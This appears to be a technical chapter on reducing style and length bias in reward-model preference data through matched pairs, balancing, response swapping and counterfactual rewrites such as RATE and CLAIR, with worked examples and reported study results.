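Every preference pair is already a block of size two, because both responses answer the same prompt. Anything that depends only on the prompt, such as the question's difficulty, affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Lamparth and colleagues state formally that comparisons determine a reward only up to an amount that depends on the prompt. Style can differ between the two responses, so it does not cancel. Matching makes the style difference small, while blocking on style keeps the difference but balances it, so that the response with more of a stylistic feature wins as often as it loses.

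### Building matched pairs

The developer chooses the features to match, usually those that an audit found to predict the label, and sets a tolerance for each. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple procedure for matching length. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They dropped the pair if one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The *Olmo 3* developers instead limited the difference in length to 100 tokens for their chat data.

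A maximum length ratio of 1.5 allows large differences between long answers, such as 1,000 tokens and 1,500, while a maximum difference of 100 tokens allows large ratios between short ones, such as 40 tokens and 140. Applying both limits would exclude both kinds of pair.

A tight tolerance rejects many pairs, so the developer needs plenty to choose from. Four responses form six pairs, and 16 form 120. The LLM-jp-4 procedure checks little more than the best and worst responses, so it can discard a prompt even when two other responses are close in length and clearly different in quality. Searching all the pairs would keep more prompts, but the average gap in quality would be smaller, which makes labelling mistakes more likely.

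The last step is to check whether the remaining pairs are balanced, because a tolerance limits the size of the gap but not its direction. The chosen response could be 20% longer in every pair and still pass. *PIKA* (2025) reports a check of this kind on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average, and the longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* reasonably concludes that length was not the main influence, but the longest of five would win only 20% of the time if length were irrelevant. Developers should also check which prompts remain, because those whose best answers need to be long will often have no close pair and can be removed unintentionally.

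### Balancing 500 pairs

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 400 of 500 pairs and shorter in 100. A rule that always picks the longer response is then right 80% of the time. There are three ways to lower the rule's accuracy to 50%.

| Method | Pairs | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| Discard 300 pairs in which the chosen response is longer | 200 | 200 |
| Give the 100 other pairs a weight of 4 | 500 | 320 |
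| Write 300 new pairs in which the chosen response is shorter | 800 | 800 |

The effective sample is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(400 × 1 + 100 × 4)² / (400 × 1² + 100 × 4²) = 640,000 / 2,000 = 320

Weighting is better than discarding here, but it counts each of the 100 pairs four times, which also multiplies the effect of any labelling mistake. Collecting new pairs gives the most data, if the budget allows. The new pairs should come from the same source models as the old ones, or the reward model may learn to recognise which model wrote a response.

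Pairs need to be balanced on the size of the length gap as well as on which response is longer. If the chosen response is 200 words longer in half of the pairs and 20 words shorter in the other half, it is 90 words longer on average, and a reward model can still lower its loss by rewarding each extra word. Singhal and colleagues therefore sorted pairs into ten-token bins by length difference and discarded pairs until, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) also uses sampling to even out the number of pairs where the chosen response is longer and where it is shorter, and adds a length penalty to the training loss.

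Discarding and weighting both need some pairs of the rarer kind, in this case those where the shorter answer wins. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) has none. It drew two of the four candidates for each prompt under an instruction to be extremely detailed, and it required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. The longer answer therefore wins in all 12,204 pairs for the smaller model. The developers may have wanted long answers, but no one can tell from these pairs whether the extra length helped.

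Some evidence suggests that having both kinds of pair improves the policy. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compared DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs whose chosen response was longer, on those whose chosen response was shorter, and on the full dataset. The full dataset gave the best average score, though some of its advantage may come from being larger than either subset.

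### Several features at once

For each style feature, the chosen response can have more than the rejected one, less, or the same amount. Five features give 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and ten give 59,049. Full balance requires each combination to be as common as its mirror image, in which the chosen and rejected responses trade places. With 500 pairs and five features, there are only about two pairs per combination on average, so many pairs will have no mirror image in the data.

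Developers can match pairs on a single predicted style score instead of on each style feature separately. To compute the score, the developer fits a style-only classifier, as in an audit, and adds up each response's style features using the classifier's weights. Suppose the classifier gives 0.4 points for every hundred extra words and 0.4 for a list. If one response is a hundred words longer and the other has a list, their style scores are equal, and the classifier predicts a 50% chance that each is preferred. The developer can keep this pair, even though it would fail a strict test on length or on lists, because its style does not help to predict its label.

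Blocking works the same way. The developer groups pairs by the gap in style score and balances each group so that the response with the higher score wins half the time. Statisticians use a similar device, the propensity score, to compare patients who differ in many respects. Using the style score this way balances only the features that went into it, and only if the classifier combines them correctly. The developer should therefore fit a new classifier to the balanced data and confirm that it does no better than chance. The classifier that produces the style score must not take the words themselves as input, because it could then pick up signs of correctness, and matching on its score would remove the difference that the reward model is meant to learn from the labels.

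### What matched pairs cannot teach

The main limit of matching is that it doesn't train the reward model to ignore style. In the formula from the first section, g is the weight on the difference in style. If the two responses in every pair have the same style, that difference is always zero, so g has no effect on the probabilities or the training loss. The reward model therefore learns no preference for style from the labels, but it keeps whatever preference it had at the start or picks one up as a side effect of other learning. A held-out set of matched pairs won't reveal the problem, because g has no effect there either.

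Nearly matched pairs carry only a little information about g. The amount in each pair grows with the square of the style gap, so a pair that differs by 100 tokens carries about a twenty-fifth as much as one that differs by 500. Suppose g is wrong by 0.1 points per hundred tokens. Within a 100-token tolerance, that error moves the win probability in a tied comparison from 50% to 52.5% at most, which is hard to detect. But if a policy writes an answer 1,000 tokens longer, the same error adds up to a full point, enough to win 73% of otherwise equal comparisons.

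Reward models can develop a length preference that their developers did not see in the data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained on 80,000 Skywork pairs gave scores that correlated with length at 0.53, although the training data are described as having no explicit preference for length. This is only suggestive, because the pairs were not matched and the longer responses may have been better.

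The missing lesson has to come from pairs with equal substance and different style. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call these pairs ties and pick the winner of each at random. If the reward model favours one style, its loss rises more on ties where that style loses than it falls on ties where that style wins, so training pushes g towards zero. They tested this on invented hotel choices in which only price, distance and rating mattered, but features such as lobby size correlated with quality in the training data. A language model trained with ordinary DPO picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data and 64% of the time when that correlation was reversed. With ties added, the figures were 92% and 87%. These ties were nearly perfect because Moya and colleagues knew the exact value of every hotel, whereas two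 written answers are rarely so clearly equal in substance.

Training on a randomly labelled tie corrects nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train first on the ordinary pairs, then on the ties whose two responses the model scores most differently. Choosing ties this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as choosing them at random, with fewer ties.

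Ordinary preference data can accidentally include pairs that tie on substance, and labeling one answer as better is then harmful. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on new facts and then built pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually right and differed only in style. Dropping those pairs would stop DPO from making correct answers less likely, but the remaining third would still teach the style of the reference answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reversed the labels on the style-only pairs and weighted them by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a factual difference.

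With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, p is 0.4 and each reversed style-only pair gets a weight of 2/3. The factual pairs push towards the reference style with a strength of 2, and the reversed pairs push back with a strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2. The two cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the style gap is the same in both groups. An equal gap is plausible here because all the chosen responses follow one template and one model wrote all the rejected ones. On such data, DPO improved accuracy with the reversal but not without it.

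### Why balanced labels can still be wrong

Balancing the 500 pairs keeps style differences in the data, so the reward model can learn to ignore length. But balancing uses the labels to decide which pairs to keep, so it goes wrong if the labels are wrong.

Suppose the labellers like long answers. The longer response is correct in 240 pairs and the shorter one in 260. The labellers pick the longer response in all 240 of the former and, mistakenly, in 160 of the latter, so it wins 400 times. Discarding 300 of those 400 pairs at random to balance the data leaves about 60 correct labels and 40 mistakes among the longer response's wins. The longer response now wins exactly half of the 200 remaining pairs, although it is correct in only about 30% of them. Balancing removed some of the mistaken labels but corrected none, and those that remain all favour the longer response.

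Now suppose the labellers don't care about length but get 10% of labels wrong at random, and longer responses really are better most of the time. About 44 of the 100 pairs in which the shorter response won are then mislabelled, compared with only 6 of the other 400. Giving the 100 pairs a weight of 4 multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter response by four in every comparison, whatever the responses contain. Balancing therefore overcorrects, and even a reward model that recognised correct answers perfectly would learn to subtract log 4, or 1.39 points, from the longer response.

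Moya and colleagues give a more general account. They show that a policy trained with DPO can acquire a style weight in two ways: because the chosen responses have more of the style on average, or because style correlates with substance. For one style feature and one measure of substance, their formula reduces to:

style weight ∝ (average style gap × average squared substance gap) − (average substance gap × average product of the two gaps)

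Each gap is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. When longer answers win exactly as often as their content justifies, the two terms cancel and the weight is zero. Balancing sets the average style gap to zero but leaves the other term, which penalizes length if longer answers tend to have more substance. The formula is an approximation for small differences in score, but it gives the same direction of effect as the example.

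In both examples, a rule that picks the longer response scores 50% on the balanced data. The usual check therefore can't show whether balancing left a bias towards length or created a bias against it.

### Weighting by what people saw

Weighting is safer when it ignores the labels. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, study cases where the options people see depend on what they like. In their example, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who do so 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the options changes nobody's choice. But three quarters of cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of dog people see all three animals. As a result, people choose the dog 50% of the time without the fish and 70% of the time with it, so the fish seems to make dogs more attractive.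 If everyone saw the same options, they would choose the dog 62.5% of the time with or without the fish.

Inverse probability weighting corrects this bias by dividing each choice by the chance that a person of that type would see those options. Among those who saw only a cat and a dog, cat people get a weight of 1/0.75 and dog people a weight of 1/0.25, and the weighted share choosing the dog is 62.5%. Another option is to control for the person's type by adding it to a regression model of their choices. Weighting requires data on whatever determined the options people saw, while regression requires data on whatever makes their preferences differ. In hotel booking data, Tomlinson and colleagues found that leaving out the weights exaggerated the importance of price, because many users saw only hotels that already suited them and picked the cheapest.

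The same thing can happen to preference data when experts ask questions that draw long answers and also like long answers more than other users do. A developer who knows which users are experts can weight each pair by the inverse of the probability that a user of that type would see that length gap. This requires overlap, because weighting can't make up for a combination of user type and length gap that never appears in the data.

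These weights depend on who saw which pair, not on which option won, so they don't change the odds within each kind of pair. The weight of 4 in the 500-pair example did depend on the label. Where a program or an expert can check the answers, developers can get the same protection by sorting pairs by whether the *correct* response is longer or shorter, then balancing the two groups. The rate of random labelling errors then stays at 10% in both groups, so these errors don't favour either length. If the labellers are biased, developers can also use the check to find which labels to fix.

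### What length balancing did in practice

Singhal and colleagues introduced the ten-token method. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated it with newer models in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, training on WebGPT and also testing on other datasets. The table compares reward models trained on ordinary and on balanced data. The two teams measured correlation differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

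| Study and test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, ordinary | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal, WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Singhal, Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Singhal, RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Bu, WebGPT, Vicuna 7B | 62.2% | 59.1% | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Bu, Vicuna 13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.27 | −0.04 |
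| Bu, Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Bu, tested on Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Bu, tested on Anthropic's dialogues | 63.4% | 63.3% | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Balancing reduced both the correlation and the accuracy in every row, though accuracy barely fell in the last. Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing overcorrects and harms performance on questions that call for long answers. Their main evidence is that the Vicuna 7B model's failure rate on "length-sensitive" pairs rose from 19% to 44%. But they call a pair length-sensitive whenever its chosen response is the longer one, whatever the question. On the remaining pairs, the failure rate fell from 64% to 37%.

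Much of this would happen even if balancing worked perfectly. Take the reward model from the first section that recognises the correct answer 70% of the time, in data where the correct answer is longer 80% of the time. Trained on those data, it follows length whenever the two cues conflict. It fails on every pair where the shorter answer is correct and on no others, so it is right 80% of the time. Trained on balanced data, it ignores length and fails 30% of the time, whether the correct answer is longer or shorter. Its accuracy on an ordinary test set falls from 80% to 70% because it no longer uses a shortcut that works there. Bu and colleagues' balanced model failed on 44% of one group and 37% of the other. Judged by how similar those two rates are, it leans slightly towards short answers but is much closer to neutral than the ordinary model.

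The trained policies give better evidence of overcorrection. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, the average answer length was 198 before PPO, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model and 125 after training with the balanced one. A reward that didn't depend on length would be unlikely to shorten answers by more than a third. Noisy labels could have produced a penalty on length in the way described above, but nobody has tested whether they did here. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers 45% of the time and the balanced policy's 25% of the time, and the rest were ties. Part of that gap may be due to GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers.

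On Stack, Singhal and colleagues' balanced reward model also led to a policy that wrote less than the starting model, 148 tokens against 203. Simulated raters still preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time, even though the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate. On RLCD, they preferred the balanced policy's answers 44% of the time. Developers therefore shouldn't accept or reject a balanced dataset on reward-model accuracy alone, especially if the test pairs have the same bias towards longer answers as the original data.

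### Swapping responses between prompts

Balancing by hand requires a list of features. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid the list by borrowing responses from other prompts. For each prompt, they take its two responses and the four responses to two other random prompts. They label each of the prompt's own responses as better than each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs, and each pair of borrowed responses as a tie, which gives six more.

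Suppose 60% of chosen responses contain bold text and 40% of rejected ones do. In the eight new pairs, the prompt's chosen response wins four times and its rejected response wins four times, so on average half of the winners contain bold text. The losers are an even mixture of other prompts' chosen and rejected responses, so on average half of them do too. Adding these eight pairs to the original one reduces the gap between winners and losers from 20 percentage points to about two. The same calculation applies to any feature, including one nobody has thought to measure.

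Most of the new pairs are easy, since an answer about bread obviously doesn't suit a question about tax. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. That expanded 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They trained both reward models from Gemma 2 9B and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
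|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| With swapped responses | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

A DPO policy trained on the new reward model's choices wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 when trained on the ordinary model's choices. Its raw win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but its length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving similarly appealing answers in fewer words. Leaving out the ties lowered the corrected win rate only slightly, to 51.7%.

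In another test, Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it at random to new answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The reward model trained with swapped responses picked answers with the phrase less often. This supports the claim that swapping works on features developers have not listed, at least when the feature is unrelated to the prompt.

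Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version in 2023, adding pairs that label a prompt's rejected response as better than a chosen response drawn at random from another prompt. Adding one such pair for every original pair cancels the average style gap exactly, because the style of chosen responses is then labeled worse as often as better. The length correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD. Accuracy rose slightly on the first two and stayed at 80% on the third. Of the changes they tried to the reward model's training, only this one did not reduce accuracy.

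Unlike balancing, swapping creates pairs that a reward model can solve by checking whether a response is on topic. In Liu and colleagues' version, a prompt's incorrect answer is the chosen response in as many of these pairs as its correct one. The new pairs therefore teach relevance but not correctness, which may be why the reasoning score fell by four points, although Liu and colleagues suggest that style affected mathematics and code less to begin with. The reward model still has to learn correctness from the original pairs, and the chosen response is the longer one in about 60% of those. Swapping also assumes that a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which isn't true of a needless refusal or of harmful instructions that the labeller was right to reject.

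## Writing counterfactual pairs that differ in one attribute

Matching, balancing and swapping all rearrange responses that models have already written. If no model wrote a short correct answer to a prompt, or a long wrong one, the developer has to create it, usually by asking a language model to change one thing in an existing response. The label then follows from the edit, so labellers' tastes can't affect it. But the label is only reliable if the edit is done correctly, and if the language model changes other things too, the reward model also learns from those changes.

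### What each kind of pair teaches

Take the first section's question about why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Four versions of a one-sentence answer cover every combination of substance and style:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct, plain | Starch in the bread recrystallises faster at fridge temperature. |
| Correct, chatty | Great question! The short answer is that starch in the bread recrystallises faster at fridge temperature. I hope that helps! |
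| Wrong, plain | Moisture in the bread evaporates faster at fridge temperature. |
| Wrong, chatty | Great question! The short answer is that moisture in the bread evaporates faster at fridge temperature. I hope that helps! |

The correct and wrong versions differ in two words, and the chatty versions add the same 11 words to each. Let b be a reward model's weight on correctness and g its weight on chattiness. The formula from the first section then shows what the model can learn from each pair.

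| Pair | Label | Score difference | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chatty, correct plain | Tie | g | Moves g towards zero |
| Correct plain, wrong plain | Correct one chosen | b | Raises b, leaves g alone |
| Correct plain, wrong chatty | Correct one chosen | b − g | Raises b, lowers g |
| Correct chatty, wrong plain | Correct one chosen | b + g | Raises b, raises g |

For a tie with score difference d, the loss is the average over the two possible labels:

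−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by one point and 1.13 when they differ by two. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss. A developer whose training software doesn't accept ties can include the pair twice with opposite labels, which has the same effect. Ties alone can't train a reward model, because a model that gives every response the same score fits them perfectly. The pairs that differ only in correctness prevent this.

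Pairing a plain correct answer with a chatty wrong one targets the bias most directly. If the reward model adds 2 for correctness (b) and 1.5 for chattiness (g), it gives the correct answer only a 62% chance of winning. Used alone, though, these pairs teach the reward model to penalise chattiness, because the loss keeps falling as g drops below zero. With b at 2, the loss is 0.47 when g is 1.5, 0.13 when g is zero and 0.05 when g is −1. Adding an equal number of pairs in which the correct answer is the chatty one makes the total loss lowest at g = 0. Adding ties instead also pulls g back towards zero, but leaves it slightly negative.

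### What a single rewrite leaves behind

A program could assemble the bread answers from fixed parts, but longer answers need a language model to rewrite them, and the model adds its own style. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrasing changed style far more than content and moved the text towards the paraphrasing model's style. Most of the shift came with the first paraphrase. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), rewriting shifted 13 style markers in consistent directions. Even with the best model, over 85% of the rewritten texts could no longer be matched to their originals by stylistic features. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers classified the writers of rewritten texts as older and as having stronger moral concerns.

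If a developer has a model write a warmer version of every answer and labels the original as chosen, every rejected response will contain traces of the rewriting model. The reward model can then fit the labels by penalising those traces instead of warmth. This is the same source-model problem, even though both versions began as one answer.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a model can learn such marks. It compares two retrieval models trained to search for a document that states the same mathematics problem as a query. One learned from 6,145 examples written by a language model, the other from 6,145 produced by a computer algebra program. On a benchmark whose documents came from a different company's language model, the first found the right document 62% of the time and the second 17%.

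The first model was trained on examples made with the benchmark's own rewriting prompt, but that explains only part of the gap. Training on language-model rewrites from two unrelated prompts closed 30 and 22 of the 45 points, while training on problems machine-translated into another language and back closed fewer than two. Much of what the model learned was evidently a general style of machine rewriting. On real duplicates, where the same problem was printed in two languages, both models did worse than before training. Reward models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to test one only on rewrites, even if a different language model wrote them.

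Passing both responses through one rewriter doesn't erase the differences they started with. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified which of five chatbots had written a response with 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the text. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were asked for short answers, and to 91.4% when they were asked for plain text. Both versions in a clean pair therefore need to come from the same original and go through the same rewriter.

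### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, get such a pair by rewriting a response and then rewriting the result back. They designed the method to measure how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores:

1. Record whether the response has the attribute, such as positive sentiment.
2. Ask a language model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to switch the attribute back in the rewritten text.
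4. Compare the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original.

One test of whether an opening vowel affects a reward model's score used a film review full of typos that begins "It wsa great". The original scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score remained −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct estimate of the vowel's effect, which is zero.

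Write R for the reward, Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The estimated effect for a response that started with the attribute is:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a response that started without it, the estimate is:

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging over all responses gives the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and those that didn't, because the two can differ substantially. A developer worried that a policy will add flattery to neutral answers needs the average for responses that originally had no flattery.

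The estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's accidental changes must follow the same pattern in both directions. Typo correction cancels because GPT-4o does it in both directions. If it adds headings only when it lengthens an answer, the headings don't cancel, and their effect counts as an effect of length. Second, the accidental changes must shift the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. If typos lower the reward more in cheerful reviews than in gloomy ones, the estimate applies to typo-free reviews rather than the originals. Reber and colleagues don't claim that real rewriters meet these conditions.

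They tested RATE by planting false correlations. In the vowel experiment, they put typos only into reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the simple comparison of average scores and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further below zero, while RATE stayed close to zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made positive reviews increasingly likely to be long. The simple comparison showed a large effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and RATE stayed near zero. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness as its correlation with complexity grew. RATE stayed nearly constant, but the true effect was unknown. The true effect was zero in both tests where it was known, so there is better evidence that RATE avoids reporting false effects than that it measures the size of real ones correctly.

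On widely used reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. It also suggested that OffsetBias, a reward model built to remove biases including length, improved on FsfairX less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity. Some of the apparent length bias in an ordinary audit therefore comes from other differences between long and short responses.

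The two rewrites can also serve as a preference pair, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* built the pairs for its skew measurements this way. Errors that cancel out in an estimate over thousands of responses can still spoil an individual pair, so pairs need more care. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, a user mentioned "task rabbit" and the original reply asked what that meant. When told to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o explained the company TaskRabbit instead. Its second rewrite also explained the company, so the two rewrites match each other in substance, although neither matches the original. But in a sample about length, the longer version claimed that foil "will definitely" keep things cool in the sun, while the shortened one said that it "can", so that pair differs in certainty as well as length.

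### CLAIR: revising as little as possible

RATE keeps the substance fixed and changes an attribute. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, an early method that does the reverse, improving the substance and leaving the rest alone. The model in training writes an answer, and a stronger model makes minimal improvements to it. The revision becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one.

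They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo judged two answers from the model in training, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The second used UltraFeedback's existing pairs, mostly from weaker models. In the third, called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer that was always labeled as better than Llama's. Token overlap is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses. Gains are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers on which Llama initially scored 41.45%.

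| Dataset | Token overlap | Best gain, any training method | Best gain, DPO | Change in answer length, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11% | +7.65 | +0.55 | +966 characters |
| Judged pairs, Llama's own answers | 39.06% | +4.65 | +4.00 | +341 |
| Judged pairs, other models' answers | 18.05% | +2.70 | +1.10 | −158 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.35% | +2.45 | −5.00 | +597 |

CLAIR got its best result with a loss that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them. Training on Stronger Preferred with the same loss lowered the score by 1.70 points. This is the most informative comparison in the study because GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response and Llama wrote every rejected one in both datasets. The better result for revisions suggests that the many incidental differences between two separately written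 answers hurt training.

The case against judged pairs is weaker. With DPO, judged pairs of Llama's own answers worked much better than CLAIR on this version of the benchmark and about equally well on a later version (+5.20 against +5.05). Each gain is also the best of 18 checkpoints from a single training run, which inflates the results for every dataset. CLAIR's average over its 18 checkpoints was +2.93.

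D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that most differences in a CLAIR pair relate directly to quality, but their data only partly support this. Only 43% of a pair's distinct tokens appear in both responses, and two answers that Llama wrote separately overlapped almost as much. The instructions asked for a revision that was "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", so even a perfect reviser would have changed three things, and being engaging is largely a matter of style. In their example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, adds praise for the city as a culinary capital, and drops a closing question to the user. We can't tell from the label which of these changes made the revision better.

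CLAIR did not hold length fixed either. Revisions that changed length too much were rejected, usually because GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task, which left about 29,000 pairs. The trained policy's answers still grew by 966 characters with DPO and by 520 with the loss that gave the best score. The CLAIR paper suggests telling the reviser not to add length, but does not test this. More than half of CLAIR's best gain came from trivia questions, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Revisions of unrelated answers are unlikely to have taught Llama much trivia, so part of the gain may reflect how the model presented knowledge it already had.

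CLAIR rewrites each response only once, so the reviser's wording appears in every chosen response and in no rejected one. A second rewrite, as in RATE, would fix this. After correcting the restaurant count, the reviser could put the original error back into its own revision. Both responses would then be in the reviser's words, including the praise, and would differ only in the count.

### Editing in both directions

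Having the rewriter improve some answers and worsen others also keeps traces of its rewriting from predicting the label. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that matter for a prompt. It then improves the dataset's rejected responses, and degrades its chosen ones, on one quality at a time. Crome labels the improved versions as chosen and the degraded versions as rejected. With equal numbers of each, detecting rewritten text doesn't help a reward model predict the label.

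The next step, filtering, may upset the balance between improvements and degradations. Liu and colleagues kept only the swapped pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted badly. If that model already scores polished, rewritten text too highly, it will get most improvements right and many degradations wrong, so the filter will keep mostly pairs in which the rewritten text loses. The filter also tends to keep failed edits. When an "improvement" makes an answer worse, a good reward model's prediction contradicts the label, so the pair stays in. Developers should therefore check the edits before filtering and count the pairs in each direction again afterwards.

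Editing one quality at a time is also hard because substance affects style. Srivastava and colleagues prove that ideal edits let a reward model recover the true weights of the qualities, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of style features. The proof assumes that editing substance leaves style unchanged, but they acknowledge elsewhere that such edits often change style too.

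To offset these side effects, they attach both responses in a pair to an unrelated prompt and label them a tie, much as in the swapping method. But these ties cover only off-topic answers. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson as rewarding bullet points only when the content is relevant, so a model could learn it and still reward bullet points in every relevant answer. Ties between two good answers teach the model not to favor a style even when the content is relevant. Crome can make these ties by rewriting the rejected response to contain the chosen one's substance while keeping its own style, but the substance doesn't always match afterwards.

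A language model that chooses the qualities can also include stylistic ones. For a prompt that asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format belongs there only because the user asked for a table, so developers should compare such lists with what they decided to reward.

### Checking the rewrites

A failed tie is especially damaging because it teaches the reward model that a real difference in substance doesn't matter. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of ties and pairs that differ only in correctness, and the rewriter has made one version wrong in a tenth of the ties. The fitted weight on correctness then falls from 2 to about 1.7.

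Rewriters lose content more often than their fluent output suggests. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 language models edit documents from 52 professions and then reverse the edit, the same round trip that RATE makes. After one round trip, similarity to the originals was 96.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, and 45.6% for GPT-4o, the model that Reber and colleagues used. The documents were several thousand tokens long and the edits were demanding, such as splitting a set of accounts by category, so short answers should lose less content.

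The obvious automatic checks can miss such losses. Laban and colleagues parsed each document into its parts, such as a recipe's ingredients, quantities and steps, and scored similarity by comparing those parts. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g therefore counted as a serious error. General measures of text similarity, and GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these scores. So a developer should compare the contents of two versions item by item instead of asking whether they mean the same.

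A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Pass both sides of the pair through the same rewriter, starting from one original.
2. List the facts, numbers, conditions and steps in each version separately, and compare the lists. Run any code and check any final answer.
3. Measure every style feature that should have stayed the same. A style-only classifier that can't use the target feature should do no better than chance at telling the two sides apart.
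4. Show people a random sample without saying which attribute the rewriter was meant to change, and ask what differs.
5. Discard failures, then repeat the measurements on what remains, since long or technical answers may fail more often than others.

The fourth step needs to ask people whether the rewriter changed the substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* asked the usual question of which version people preferred, and the answer doesn't show this. Even if people find no failures in a sample of 100 pairs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

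Developers can also use RATE to test whether the rewriter changed only the target attribute. If it did, switching that attribute back should restore the original distribution of rewards. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift in rewards after they switched the sentiment of Anthropic's dialogues and then switched it back. Such a shift is a sign that the rewriter changed something else too, so developers who see one shouldn't pair originals with rewrites.

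### Attributes that resist clean editing

A program can easily add or remove bold type, exclamation marks, greetings and sign-offs without the incidental changes a rewriter can introduce. Lists are nearly as easy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates its list feature with two versions of an answer about exercise, and both name the same three benefits.

Its example for length is much less well controlled. A ten-word answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day, adds resistance training, mentions cortisol and says that people "may" benefit. It contains more information, more jargon and a hedge, so a preference for either version is weak evidence about the effect of length. Padding with filler, as in the radiator example, isolates length better.

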